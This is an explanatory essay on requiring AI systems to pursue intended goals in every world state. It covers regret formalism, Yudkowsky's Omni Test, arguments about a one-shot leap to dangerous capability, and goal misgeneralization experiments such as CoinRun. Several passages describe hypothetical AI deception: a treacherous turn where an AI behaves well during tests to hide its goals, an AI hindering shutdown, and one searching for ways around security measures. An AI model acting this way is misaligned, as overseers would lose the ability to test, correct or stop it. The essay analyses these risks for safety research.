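# Robust Goal Pursuit Across All World States as a Requirement for Safe Superintelligence

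## What it means to pursue a goal under every distribution of world states

Robust goal pursuit across all world states is a condition that some AI safety researchers place on very capable AI systems. The system should pursue the goal its designers intended, or at least cause no catastrophe, in every situation it could face, including ones nobody thought of while building or testing it. The condition matters most for superintelligence. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, take that term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for a system "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". They want agents that behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers", and they think no amount of testing can justify confidence in that on its own. A superintelligent system might carry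 out plans beyond anything its programmers have experienced or imagined, so the situations that matter may have little in common with the ones they tested.

In a toy example that recurs in the research literature, a mouse runs through a maze that contains a piece of cheese. The *world state* is the complete configuration of the mouse's environment, including the positions of the walls and the cheese, the mouse's starting point, and anything else that affects what happens, whether or not the mouse can perceive it. A *distribution* assigns a probability to each world state. The mouse encounters world states from the *training distribution* during training and from the *deployment distribution* in use, and any difference between the two is a *distributional shift*. The mouse's *policy* is the rule that maps its observations to its actions.

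There are different kinds of distribution shift. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI weather reporter that learns from stations where the temperature averages 10°C. Reports from hotter countries, averaging 20°C, are a fairly mild shift. In another case, the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". Each single reading still looks ordinary but no longer depends on the weather, so a system that keeps relying on the gauge will give wrong answers without ever seeing an unusual input.

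### Having a goal already involves some robustness

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, starts from a small computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the current guess with another number while the program is running, it still reaches the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or produce nonsense. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, its basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. A team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint is an optimizing system, because if someone knocks out some walls at night, the team rebuilds them the next day. A satellite is not, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a small nudge.

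*Goal-directedness*, in this sense, is a system's tendency to bring about a certain outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances. It comes in degrees, and people disagree about where it begins. Flint's definition includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as a case of weak optimization. A barrier on the slope stops the ball, whereas a capable robot tasked with getting it to the bottom would lift it over. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a paper on simulated creatures, summarizes the account of the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, who uses the same picture of basins but excludes the ball because he reserves the term "goal-directedness" for systems far from physical equilibrium.

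However, every basin has limits, so a goal-directed system can recover from some disturbances but never from all of them. If a building site were scrambled so badly that no builders survived, no house would appear. In Flint's terms, the requirement for superintelligence is that the basin include every state the world might be in and that the target be the right one. A wide basin does not ensure the right target. Flint observes that a microscopic change to a few memory registers could make a vase-moving robot carry the vase to a different place just as effectively.

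In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how far a system has a goal by how much assuming the goal helps to predict what the system does. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves toward it 80 percent of the time. Predictions that assume the mouse seeks cheese, with whatever degree of competence best fits its moves, have an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for predicting by coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese. The measure is 0 for a mouse that wanders at random and 0.69 for one that always reaches the cheese.

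MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their goal-directedness score depends on the distribution on which it is measured. If the cheese were always in the top-left corner, "seeks cheese" and "goes to the corner" would predict a mouse's moves equally well. They suggest that a true goal might be one that still predicts behavior after the distribution shifts, while a spurious goal predicts well on a particular distribution, perhaps only because it correlates with the true one. On that view, saying which goal a system has is a claim about how it would act in states nobody has observed.

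Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its route fits all three goals. In a maze without cheese, every route serves a cheese-seeker equally well, so pursuit looks just like aimless wandering. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This seems right as a warning against confident claims about what a system "really" wants. It is a weaker objection to the requirement itself, because one can state the requirement entirely in terms of how well a system's results meet the designers' goal, without deciding which goal, if any, the system has. But the designers' goal can be vague too, and they still have to decide what counts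 as achieving it, even in states they have never considered.

### Keeping the skill and losing the aim

Vladimir Mikulik (2019) argued in *2-D Robustness* that measuring robustness on a single scale hides a distinction that matters a great deal for safety. A system has *capability robustness* if it stays competent in new situations, and *goal robustness* (Mikulik's word is "alignment") if its competence stays directed at the intended goal. A mouse in an unfamiliar maze might miss the cheese because it blunders into walls, which is a failure of capability, or because it runs flawlessly to the corner where the cheese used to be, which is a failure of goal robustness. More capability robustness is good only if goal robustness keeps up with it. For some systems, one would prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong goal, since a competent system with the wrong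 goal might, for instance, hinder attempts to shut it down.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term goal misgeneralization, adopted from Shah and colleagues, for failures in which an agent capably pursues the wrong goal. They too think these failures may be more dangerous than failures of capability, because a capable agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one risks only accidents. This contrast is fair for game-playing agents, but less so for a system that runs a power grid, where an accident could itself be a catastrophe. A requirement that covers every state should therefore count both kinds of failure.

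It is hard to tell from the outside whether a system failed because it planned badly or because it pursued the wrong goal. Mikulik acknowledged having no obvious way to measure the two axes. Commenters on the post added that if we assume a clumsy planner with the right goal plans perfectly, its behavior will seem to reveal some other goal. One reply was that people can usually do more than observe behavior. They can prompt a system differently or train it a little further and see whether the failure disappears. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal criterion that compares two explanations of an agent's behavior in a new environment, one in which it is optimizing some reward function and one in which it is a mechanism that optimizes nothing in particular. By this criterion, the agent has misgeneralized its goal if the first explanation makes the observed behavior more probable while the intended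 reward stays low. They checked the criterion in a small grid environment, but with more complex agents the result depends on which reward functions and mechanisms the comparison includes.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, had to reach a goal square on grids written out as text. Mirroring or rotating the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference to its performance, which suggests that the task, rather than incidental features of the layout, was driving its moves. Its accuracy fell as the grids grew larger and the walls denser, and lack of skill seems the natural explanation. When the researchers put a key in a maze that had no door to unlock, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs,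 and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. It still reached the goal square in 98.9 percent of these runs, and its behavior alone does not show whether the detours came from a lack of skill or from a second goal.

### The requirement in symbols

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, supply most of the notation. Write $\theta$ for a world state (they say "level", and it fixes both how things start and how the environment responds to actions), $R$ for the intended goal, and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the result, measured by $R$, that policy $\pi$ can expect in $\theta$. The *regret* of the policy is how far it falls short of the best achievable result in the same state:

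$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Under a distribution $\Lambda$, the regret $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average of these figures, with each state weighted by its probability. The requirement on a policy $\pi$ is then

$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every distribution }\Lambda\text{ in a set }\mathcal{L},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall that the designers will tolerate.

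Regret is a more useful measure than the result itself because some mazes wall the cheese off completely. Every policy scores zero in those mazes, so a designer who looked only at the worst result over all mazes could not tell a good policy from a useless one. Every policy also has zero regret there, so worst-case regret compares policies on the mazes where the choice of policy makes a difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that optimizing the worst-case result instead of worst-case regret can permit goal misgeneralization when some situations offer little to any policy.

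The meaning of the requirement depends on the set $\mathcal{L}$. If $\mathcal{L}$ holds a single distribution, the requirement is *average-case*, and the policy is judged by its expected result under that distribution. Under a *worst-case* requirement, the policy is judged by the least favorable state allowed. Operations researchers have worked with both for decades. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys an intermediate approach, in which a decision-maker guards against the worst distribution in a chosen set. It traces this approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. According to the survey, average-case methods unrealistically assume that the distribution is known exactly. Worst-case methods can be too conservative because they treat every state in the set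 alike, however improbable.

A system's average value can be far higher than its worst-case value. A hypothetical system faces 10,000 equally likely situations. It achieves a value of 1 in all but one, where it achieves 0 and a better policy would have achieved 1. Its average value is 0.9999, and its regret is 0.0001. If the probabilities change so that the bad situation has half the total probability, the average drops to 0.5, even though the system and the situations are the same. The worst-case value is 0 under both distributions.

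### Why all distributions come down to all states

For a policy that can see which state it is in, keeping regret to at most $\varepsilon$ under every distribution of world states is equivalent to keeping it to at most $\varepsilon$ in every state. Regret under a distribution is an average of single-state regrets, and an average never exceeds the largest number in it. So if regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, it is at most $\varepsilon$ under every distribution. Conversely, a distribution can put all its probability on any one state, so a bound that holds under every distribution also holds in each state.

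"Regret under a distribution" could also mean the shortfall from whichever single policy does best on that distribution as a whole, which in general is a different quantity. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the two quantities are equal when the policy observes the state. In that case, a single policy can do in each state $\theta$ what the best policy for $\theta$ would do. This policy is optimal in every state, so it is also optimal on average, whatever the probabilities. It follows that a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for every distribution exactly when its largest regret over all distributions is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest that any policy can achieve, which here is zero.

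This simplification means that nobody has to forecast the deployment distribution, and that a single bad state violates the requirement however rarely it occurs. It holds only if $\mathcal{L}$ contains the distributions that concentrate on single states. *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) similarly notes that distributionally robust optimization becomes strict worst-case optimization when all distributions are allowed. Many of the sets that Kuhn and colleagues describe are much smaller, such as all distributions within a certain distance of a reference distribution estimated from past data. If no more than one percent of the total probability can shift among the 10,000 situations, the system in the example still averages at least 0.9899, so its one bad situation barely lowers the average.

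The argument fails when the system cannot observe which state it is in. Suppose a prize lies behind either the left door or the right door, and nothing the system observes indicates which. Each state has its own best policy, but the system cannot combine the two because it cannot tell when to use which. Always going left has regret 0 in one state and 1 in the other. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 0.5 in both, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. If the two states are equally likely, every policy has an average regret of 0.5, even though each does as well as any system with the same information could. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this remaining regret irreducible. When it is large, no policy can keep regret below a small $\varepsilon$ in every state, and high regret no longer shows that a system is incompetent or has the wrong goal.

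Some theorists simplify the problem by assuming that the agent knows which distributional shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider systems that supply a suitable policy for each shift, and Friedl and colleagues follow them in defining an agent as a map from shifts to policies. In their example, a weather reporter learns that the gauge has jammed and then estimates the wind from its other measurements. A deployed system, however, often has to discover for itself that anything has changed.

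### How much the requirement demands

Requiring a system to pursue a goal under every distribution of world states can be a modest engineering standard or a nearly impossible one, depending on which states the requirement covers, what result the system must achieve in each, and whether the guarantee is certain or probabilistic.

The range of states is the hardest of these to define. Soares and Fallenstein ask which "possible realities" to consider and what distribution over them to use when evaluating an agent. They discuss an early answer by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who allowed every computable environment and gave simpler ones more weight. That answer places the agent outside its environment, but a real AI system is part of the world it acts on. Leaving out states is also risky. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment in which an evolutionary search program, tasked with producing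 an oscillator circuit, turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the board's seemingly relevant features would not have included this possibility, so a guarantee covering every simulated state would not have covered what the real circuit did. Richens and Everitt explicitly limit their analysis to shifts that alter variables already in the model, such as moving an object or adding noise. They exclude changes to the objective and shifts that introduce new variables. The Omni Test is an extreme case, a thought experiment about whether a system would stay safe if it suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful.

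The requirement must also specify what result the system has to achieve in each state. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if its policy is optimal for the training objective under every shift, which amounts to setting $\varepsilon$ to zero. Such an agent can still do badly by the goal its designers had in mind where the training objective failed to capture that goal. A much weaker version requires only that the system avoid catastrophe. In the formula, every non-catastrophic outcome gets the value 1 and every catastrophic one gets 0. Mediocre work in the 9,999 ordinary situations then doesn't lower the system's score, and only the one situation where things could go badly wrong matters. A system that does very little might pass, at least where doing little is safe, which excludes cases such as stopping dead on a motorway. The weak version is therefore easier to meet, but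 meeting it doesn't show that the system is useful.

A guarantee can also be certain or probabilistic. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to withstand most small changes to their inputs instead of all of them. They report a better balance between average and worst-case performance, with much less computation than worst-case training. This seems reasonable for image recognition, but "most" depends on a distribution. The system in the example succeeds 99.99 percent of the time when all 10,000 situations are equally likely, and 50 percent of the time when the bad situation has half the probability. Requiring success "most" of the time under every possible distribution is therefore a worst-case requirement, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the bad situation, where the system always fails. A probabilistic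 guarantee is also different from doubt about whether a guarantee holds. An engineer who is 99 percent confident that a system has no bad state is still making a worst-case claim, and the remaining one percent reflects doubt about the evidence for it.

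## The case for requiring safety in every state, and the case against

It would be good for an AI to stay safe in every state it could face, but people disagree about whether designers should require this, because it may cost a great deal and there may be no way to show that a system meets the requirement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, makes the most uncompromising case for requiring it.

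### The Omni Test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes the Omni Test, in which an AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome by choosing it. A design passes if we should expect it to stay aligned, avoid catastrophe or fail safely under these conditions. If designers can predict that an agent meant to act in the real world might turn destructive in this test, they should treat that as a bug.

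People often argue that an AI is safe because there is something it can't do. For example, they might say it can't find a way onto the internet, or can't become much more capable before someone notices and presses the pause button. Each of these claims sets an upper limit on an agent that may be smarter than the people making the claim, and Yudkowsky thinks they have no good way to become very confident in that limit. The argument is therefore that the case for safety shouldn't rest on such limits, so the test considers an agent that might know anything and do anything.

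Yudkowsky argues that a failure matters even if it shows up only in such an outlandish state, and he compares it to a bug in a rocket's code. If NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash the code and make the engines explode, nobody there would be reassured that no such alignment is due for a hundred years. They would say the program has a major bug, because a failure in one specific case means that the code handles some general case wrongly. In the same way, an AI that would do harm if it had the power already aims at harm in some sense, and only its weakness holds it back. He applies this to the AI's internal computations too. If the program is searching for a way around a security measure, the design is already faulty, even if everyone expects the search to find nothing.

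The rocket analogy is weaker than it looks, because engineers don't call a bridge defective if it would collapse under an infinite load. They design it for the heaviest load it will have to carry, plus a margin. An AI with a slightly wrong goal might likewise behave well across everything it will ever be able to do, and go wrong only with powers it will never have. Bridge engineers can set a limit because they know roughly how heavy traffic gets, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for a superintelligent agent. The argument from rockets therefore depends on the earlier claim that people can't bound what such an agent will know or do. Someone who thinks they can, for a particular system over a particular period, has much less reason to accept the test.

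The test assumes omniscience as an extreme so that designers don't have to guess where the real limit of an agent's knowledge lies. That real agents will never be omniscient is therefore a weak objection. The essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that they won't be because of chaos, the tendency of some systems to magnify tiny differences until prediction fails. Even single neurons can behave chaotically, which suggests that no intelligence could predict some facts about what a person will do next. A reply to the essay describes an AI that could imitate 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each running at 100 times human speed. That AI wouldn't be omniscient, but its makers would still have very little idea what it could and couldn't work out.

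The test is also easier to pass than it sounds, because an agent can pass by failing safely. It only has to notice that something strange has happened and stop, for instance by suspending itself until a person investigates, even if it has no idea what to do with unlimited power. Yudkowsky contrasts two ways of handling a sudden gain in ability. Programmers can watch for it and pause the AI themselves, which works only if the gain is slow enough for them to react. Or the AI can pause itself whenever it acquires an ability that nobody has approved. This removes the need for programmers to react in time, but the AI has to recognize its own gains.

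Yudkowsky also doesn't want to give up outside precautions. If developers have built an AI that doesn't want unapproved contact with the outside world, they can still put its hardware in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case they were wrong about what it wants. Estimates of the AI's real abilities become useful again here, since the cage only has to hold an agent with realistic powers. He objects only to making the cage the main reason to feel safe.

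### One leap from harmless mistakes to fatal ones

Another argument for robustness doesn't depend on omnipotence. Yudkowsky's later essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that developers can correct an AI system's mistakes only if they survive them. They therefore have to train the system while it is too weak or too confined to cause a disaster, and its good behavior then has to carry over to conditions in which it could kill everyone. The training distribution gives zero probability to every state in which a mistake would be fatal, while the deployment distribution gives some of those states positive probability. A policy can have zero regret on every state it met in training and still be catastrophic in the first dangerous one, because its training score doesn't depend on what it would do there.

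*AGI Ruin* gives several reasons to expect this shift to be large. A million failed attempts at a task like building nanotechnology would be too expensive, so the training environment has to be cheaper than the real thing as well as safer. Greater intelligence also changes the conditions, because it opens up options that a weaker system didn't have. Some problems may not appear until a system is dangerous. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that deliberately makes its behavior look more aligned to deceive its programmers. If this problem appears about as early as the average one, then roughly half of the alignment problems of superintelligence first appear after it. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems ahead of time in the laboratory, which helps to the extent that they foresee all of the problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on the real versions.

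The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gave a more measured version in a talk at the University of Texas at Austin. He calls a situation a "dangerous input" if it gives an AI an option with a non-trivial chance of disempowering humanity, and a "safe input" if it doesn't. Developers can train and study the AI on safe inputs as much as they like. The AI then has to reject that option on the first dangerous input and every later one, and developers can't undo a takeover and try another training method.

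Carlsmith thinks it matters whether an input is safe because the system is a weaker predecessor or because the fully capable system has no way to do serious harm. He would much rather developers raise a system's capabilities while it is still confined, learn how it behaves, and only then give it more options. Otherwise they face an unfamiliar system and a dangerous situation at the same time.

Carlsmith isn't very worried by the lack of second chances in itself. He can be confident that his friend Bob wouldn't shoot him if handed a gun, although Bob has never had the opportunity. The first crewed moon landing also succeeded, after many tests of the parts and of close analogues of the mission. He worries more about several complications. People may be unable to judge the quality of superhuman work, and when they do spot bad behavior they may not know how to get rid of it. Some harmless tests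 are impossible to set up, such as showing the AI a technology that doesn't exist yet. Worst of all, the AI might be working against the tests. The moon landing is only partly reassuring as a precedent, because the spacecraft couldn't do that.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long argued with Yudkowsky about these questions, expects laboratory experiments to be more informative. He thinks researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking (when an AI exploits flaws in how people score it) in advance, and test their fixes in a way that should carry over to preventing an AI takeover. If deception by AI systems turns out to be a problem, he gives better than even odds that researchers can study it the same way.

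By itself, the argument from one leap supports requiring good behavior only in the dangerous states an AI will actually meet, which is weaker than requiring safety in every conceivable state. The difference may be small in practice. Nobody can list those dangerous states in advance, and later systems will keep meeting new ones, so designers would need a guarantee that covers a broad range of them.

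### Why not just test carefully?

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, describes an alternative to requiring safety in every state, which he attributes to critics of AI doomsday scenarios. Developers would keep the AI in a simulated environment, put it through many realistic trials, and release it only if it kept behaving benevolently. Bostrom's answer is the *treacherous turn*. An unfriendly AI smart enough to know about the trials has a reason to behave well during them and show its real goals only once people can no longer stop it.

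Danaher, a legal scholar, compares Bostrom's answer with an argument in the philosophy of religion. Sceptical theists hold that suffering which seems pointless may serve some good beyond human understanding, so we can't infer that it is pointless. Bostrom similarly argues that we can't infer that an AI is benevolent because it seems so, and he too appeals to a mind far beyond ours. Danaher is troubled by where this reasoning leads. If an AI can also hide how capable it is, then perhaps Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing system Watson was already dangerous and waiting to act. One could take this as a sign that the idea is absurd, since engineers constantly and successfully rely on past performance, and refusing to do so for AI resembles David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. One could also accept the conclusion and shut down all AI research. Danaher doesn't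 say which response is right, but he thinks people on both sides need to settle how seriously to take a scenario that is merely possible.

Yudkowsky replies with an analogy in which someone is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, through a transaction that would let them steal ten billion from you if they were a con man. Asking them for five-dollar bills on Tuesday won't help you find out whether they are one. Both an altruist and a con man would hand over the bills, and you can't use evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses to decide between them.

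Some made-up numbers show how much this concedes to testing and how much it doesn't. Suppose engineers start out 70 percent confident that an AI is safe. They give 20 percent to its being unsafe in a way that trials will expose, and 10 percent to its being unsafe and able to imitate a safe system perfectly. If the AI passes every trial, the 20 percent drops out, and the probability that it is safe becomes

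$$\frac{0.70}{0.70+0.10}=0.875.$$

The trials were worth running because they raised confidence from 70 to 87.5 percent. But the probability of a perfect imitator also rose, from 10 to 12.5 percent, and further trials of the same kind will not raise confidence further.

So the result depends heavily on the initial probability of a perfect imitator, which largely answers Danaher's worry about paralysis. To imitate a safe system, an agent must be able to model its testers and plan around them. There was little reason to suspect Watson of that, so its record was good evidence about it. The comparison with Hume fails for a similar reason, because the sun has no goals that would be served by rising only until people depend on it. But for a superintelligent agent with unknown goals, the probability of an imitator is not negligible, so the con man reply has force.

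Other kinds of evidence could still separate the two hypotheses. Yudkowsky himself mentions monitoring an AI's thought processes to record the first intention to hide anything, before the AI can conceal it. *The Ultimate Testing Grounds* proposes something closer to running the Omni Test as an experiment. Engineers would give the AI false beliefs, so that it acts as if it had a miraculous power to decide whether some outcome happens, with no one ever finding out. An ordinary trap, such as an internet cable that seems unguarded, has to be physically built, and the AI has to mistake it for an oversight. The proposed test would reveal a great deal if it worked, but it assumes that engineers can plant beliefs the AI won't see through and that the AI has a definite utility function to test.

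Carlsmith also thinks we can learn more from behavior than the con man example implies. His trust in Bob comes mostly from how Bob and other people behave, since neuroscience reveals little about what Bob wants. Researchers can observe an AI in far more situations than they could arrange for a person, and they can see how its behavior changes under different kinds of training. He hopes this could justify roughly as much trust in an AI as people place in one another. He adds that he wouldn't want to give a human the option of taking over the world either.

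### Is the requirement too strong, or even well defined?

No human or machine can be perfectly safe. In an online exchange about whether an AI could learn to remain correctable, Christiano agreed that his approach wouldn't produce a perfectly safe system. Perfect safety would require, among other things, a perfect understanding of physics and of every moral fact that might matter. An AI that sincerely tries to do what people want could still cause a disaster in a physics experiment, or simulate minds in enough detail that they suffer, without realizing it had done wrong. Christiano calls these mistakes and uses "alignment" only for whether the AI is trying to do what its operators want. He thinks one can reasonably ask for sensible trade-offs, for example between the risk of catastrophe and the harm of doing nothing. He admits that nobody, including him, has a convincing definition of this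 milder goal.

The Omni Test would miss this danger, because a well-meaning but ignorant AI that was given every fact would know not to run the experiment. Omniscience is close to the worst case for an agent with bad aims, but it removes the danger from one that merely lacks knowledge. A design could therefore behave perfectly in the extreme scenario and still cause a catastrophe in ordinary use. Christiano made much the same complaint about a proposal to define alignment by how well an AI would do with infinite computing power. He replied that such a definition does not describe how the system behaves in the real world.

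Another objection is that a guarantee covering everything has no clear meaning. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that claims about general competence or robustness are undefined until someone specifies the tasks, their probabilities, how to score performance, and the resources the system may use. For instance, an agent that must succeed 99 percent of the time will fall short if just over 1 percent of the total probability is moved to a task it fails.

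Majumdar concludes that arbitrarily small shifts can overturn a claim of competence, but the proof doesn't establish this. An agent that never failed under the original distribution would still count as competent after any shift of less than 1 percent. Arbitrarily small shifts can disqualify such an agent only if the standard tolerates no failures. The proof of a companion theorem, about perturbed tasks, has the same gap.

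The tolerable failure rate for catastrophes is close to zero, so the gap offers little reassurance. But the theorem assumes an agent that fails in at least one state. If no state leads to catastrophe, no rearrangement of the probabilities can produce one. For catastrophes, the result therefore supports advocates of the requirement, who want to eliminate the bad states rather than rely on their being rare.

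For a finite list of tasks, Majumdar also finds that the worst distribution is the one concentrated on the worst task, and he concludes that a coherent claim must name a distribution or restrict the set of them. That seems too quick, because the score on the worst task is a definite number that anyone can compute without naming a distribution. But the claim does have to specify the list of tasks. If the list includes every problem that anyone could pose, some will be impossible for any program to solve. If someone narrows the list until success is possible, the success is due entirely to the narrowing. This is a serious difficulty for a promise to *solve* everything, but it matters less for a promise to avoid catastrophe, since an agent can decline a problem it can't solve.

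Minai (2025) argues in *Bounded Alignment* that perfect alignment is incompatible with general intelligence, even in principle. Without autonomy, creativity and the ability to keep learning, a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would make bad choices and constantly need instructions, but these qualities would also enable it to deceive, disobey and do harm. Minai therefore recommends *bounded alignment*, meaning behavior that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, though not necessarily optimal. People expect no more than this from well-behaved humans and trained animals.

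Part of this argument is too quick to infer what an agent will do from what it could do. A surgeon could kill a patient on the operating table, but that doesn't make surgeons unreliable. Minai's point about learning is stronger. An agent that keeps learning over a very long life might lose whatever good "factory settings" it started with, so a guarantee about it when it left the laboratory would be weak evidence of how it would behave ten years later.

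Acting safely "almost always" is also a worrying standard for a powerful system. If the system makes a million consequential decisions a day and 99.9999 percent are acceptable, it makes about one unacceptable decision every day. Society copes with less reliable people because one person can do only limited damage and others can step in, but a superintelligent agent might not face either limit.

Ortega (2025), in *Beyond Alignment*, would put most of the effort into the stepping in. Ortega compares general AI to stem cells, which can turn into almost any kind of cell but can also become cancers, so the body keeps few of them and regulates them heavily. On this view, designers can't fix a set of values in advance for a system that reinterprets its goals as it meets new situations. They should stress-test it, monitor it continuously, build in ways to shut it down, and hold people responsible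 for the harm it causes. Nobody has designed a car that can't crash, but seatbelts, airbags and traffic laws keep the damage down. (Ortega calls this approach "robustness", by which he means the resilience of society and AI together, not a property of the AI alone.)

For most of the harm that AI can do, such as bad medical advice or fraud, this looks right, and the Omni Test would be a strange tool to use. Ortega grants that reacting to failures is a mistake if the reaction comes too late, and the argument from one leap is about those cases. A manufacturer can recall a faulty car after the first crash because the people who could order the recall are still alive, but a superintelligence's first failure might leave no one able to correct it.

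### Avoiding catastrophe instead of acting optimally

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to require optimal action in every state, the version of the requirement on which the two sides look furthest apart. Minai explicitly settles for acceptable behavior, and a design can pass the Omni Test by shutting itself down. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he isn't asking for provable alignment, an exact match with human values, or certainty that an AI won't kill everyone. He would accept an AI that carried out a hugely important engineering task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also doesn't think the problem is impossible, and writes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

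Treating a failure under omnipotence as a bug is consistent with accepting 50 percent odds, because the Omni Test is a standard for designs, and the 50 percent reflects doubt about whether a design works. Yudkowsky calls the first line of defense "a reasonable expectation of omni-safety", which is much weaker than proof.

Alignment is still hard if the only requirement is to avoid catastrophe. *AGI Ruin* points out that a sponge is safe, but building one does nothing to stop another developer from destroying the world six months later. Yudkowsky wants a system powerful enough to prevent that, and he agrees with Minai that such power is dangerous. Minai concludes that people should expect less of alignment, whereas Yudkowsky compares the system to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only because its builders actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down.

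People still disagree about whether the requirement can leave out unlikely states. In a discussion attached to *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, one commenter asked whether an AI made up of many subsystems must stay safe even if one of them becomes omniscient while the others don't. The commenter thought this would be nice to have but very ambitious, and didn't expect large gaps in power to open up without the AI systems noticing. Someone replied by insisting that the design should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or suspend the whole system. The replier also asked what would keep the AI safe if such a gap did open up. Another participant pointed out that the first commenter had called the scenario unlikely but had never said it would be safe.

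Whether a system should have to be safe in a given state probably depends on how hard that is to achieve. A check that suspends the system when one part outgrows the rest might be easy to add, in which case the odds of that happening matter little. Making every subsystem safe alongside an omniscient one could mean redesigning the whole system, and then it matters a good deal whether the chance of such a gap in capability is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

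## How a learned goal can fail outside the training distribution

An AI system can receive the right reward throughout its training and still learn the wrong goal. This failure, called *goal misgeneralization*, is a problem for safety in every state because it doesn't show up in the states the system was trained on.

### Why a correct reward isn't enough

Suppose developers reward the mouse for reaching the cheese, which happens to be in the upper right corner of every training maze. Reaching that corner is then a *proxy goal*, one that differs from the intended goal but leads to nearly the same behavior in training. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train such agents, adjusts the policy according to the rewards its actions earn. The mouse earns the same rewards in these mazes whichever goal it pursues, so further training in them would not make a mouse that seeks the corner seek the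 cheese instead.

The difference appears when someone moves the cheese to the lower left. That maze is a *distinguishing situation*, in which pursuing the proxy goal gives a clearly worse result, judged by the intended goal.

The mouse's reward function is correct, since it gives the right score wherever the cheese is. The failure arises because none of the training mazes called for different behavior under the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this failure from specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the system exploits their mistake.

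### The CoinRun experiment

Langosco and colleagues produced this failure in CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million steps of training on 100,000 levels, the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, still getting past the obstacles competently. The researchers saw the same behavior across ten training runs with different random seeds.

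Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reran the *CoinRun* experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent by running into it, so the trained agent's score alone is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin. They think the 3.63-point difference plausibly comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco's team used a different baseline, a policy that cannot see the coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than that policy did, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

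"Go right" and "go to the wall" also fit the training levels equally well. To separate them, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. However, the critic, a component used in training to estimate how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to those estimates. A single correct reward had therefore produced different proxies in two parts of the same system, neither of them involving the coin.

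Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, about 2,000 of 100,000, made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels, and more randomization helped further. The crude program, which ignored the coin, still ran into it a little over half the time. If an agent that only went right did the same, it would have missed the coin in fewer than 1 percent of all training levels. Seeking the coin therefore earned only slightly more reward, but that was enough to change what the agent learned.

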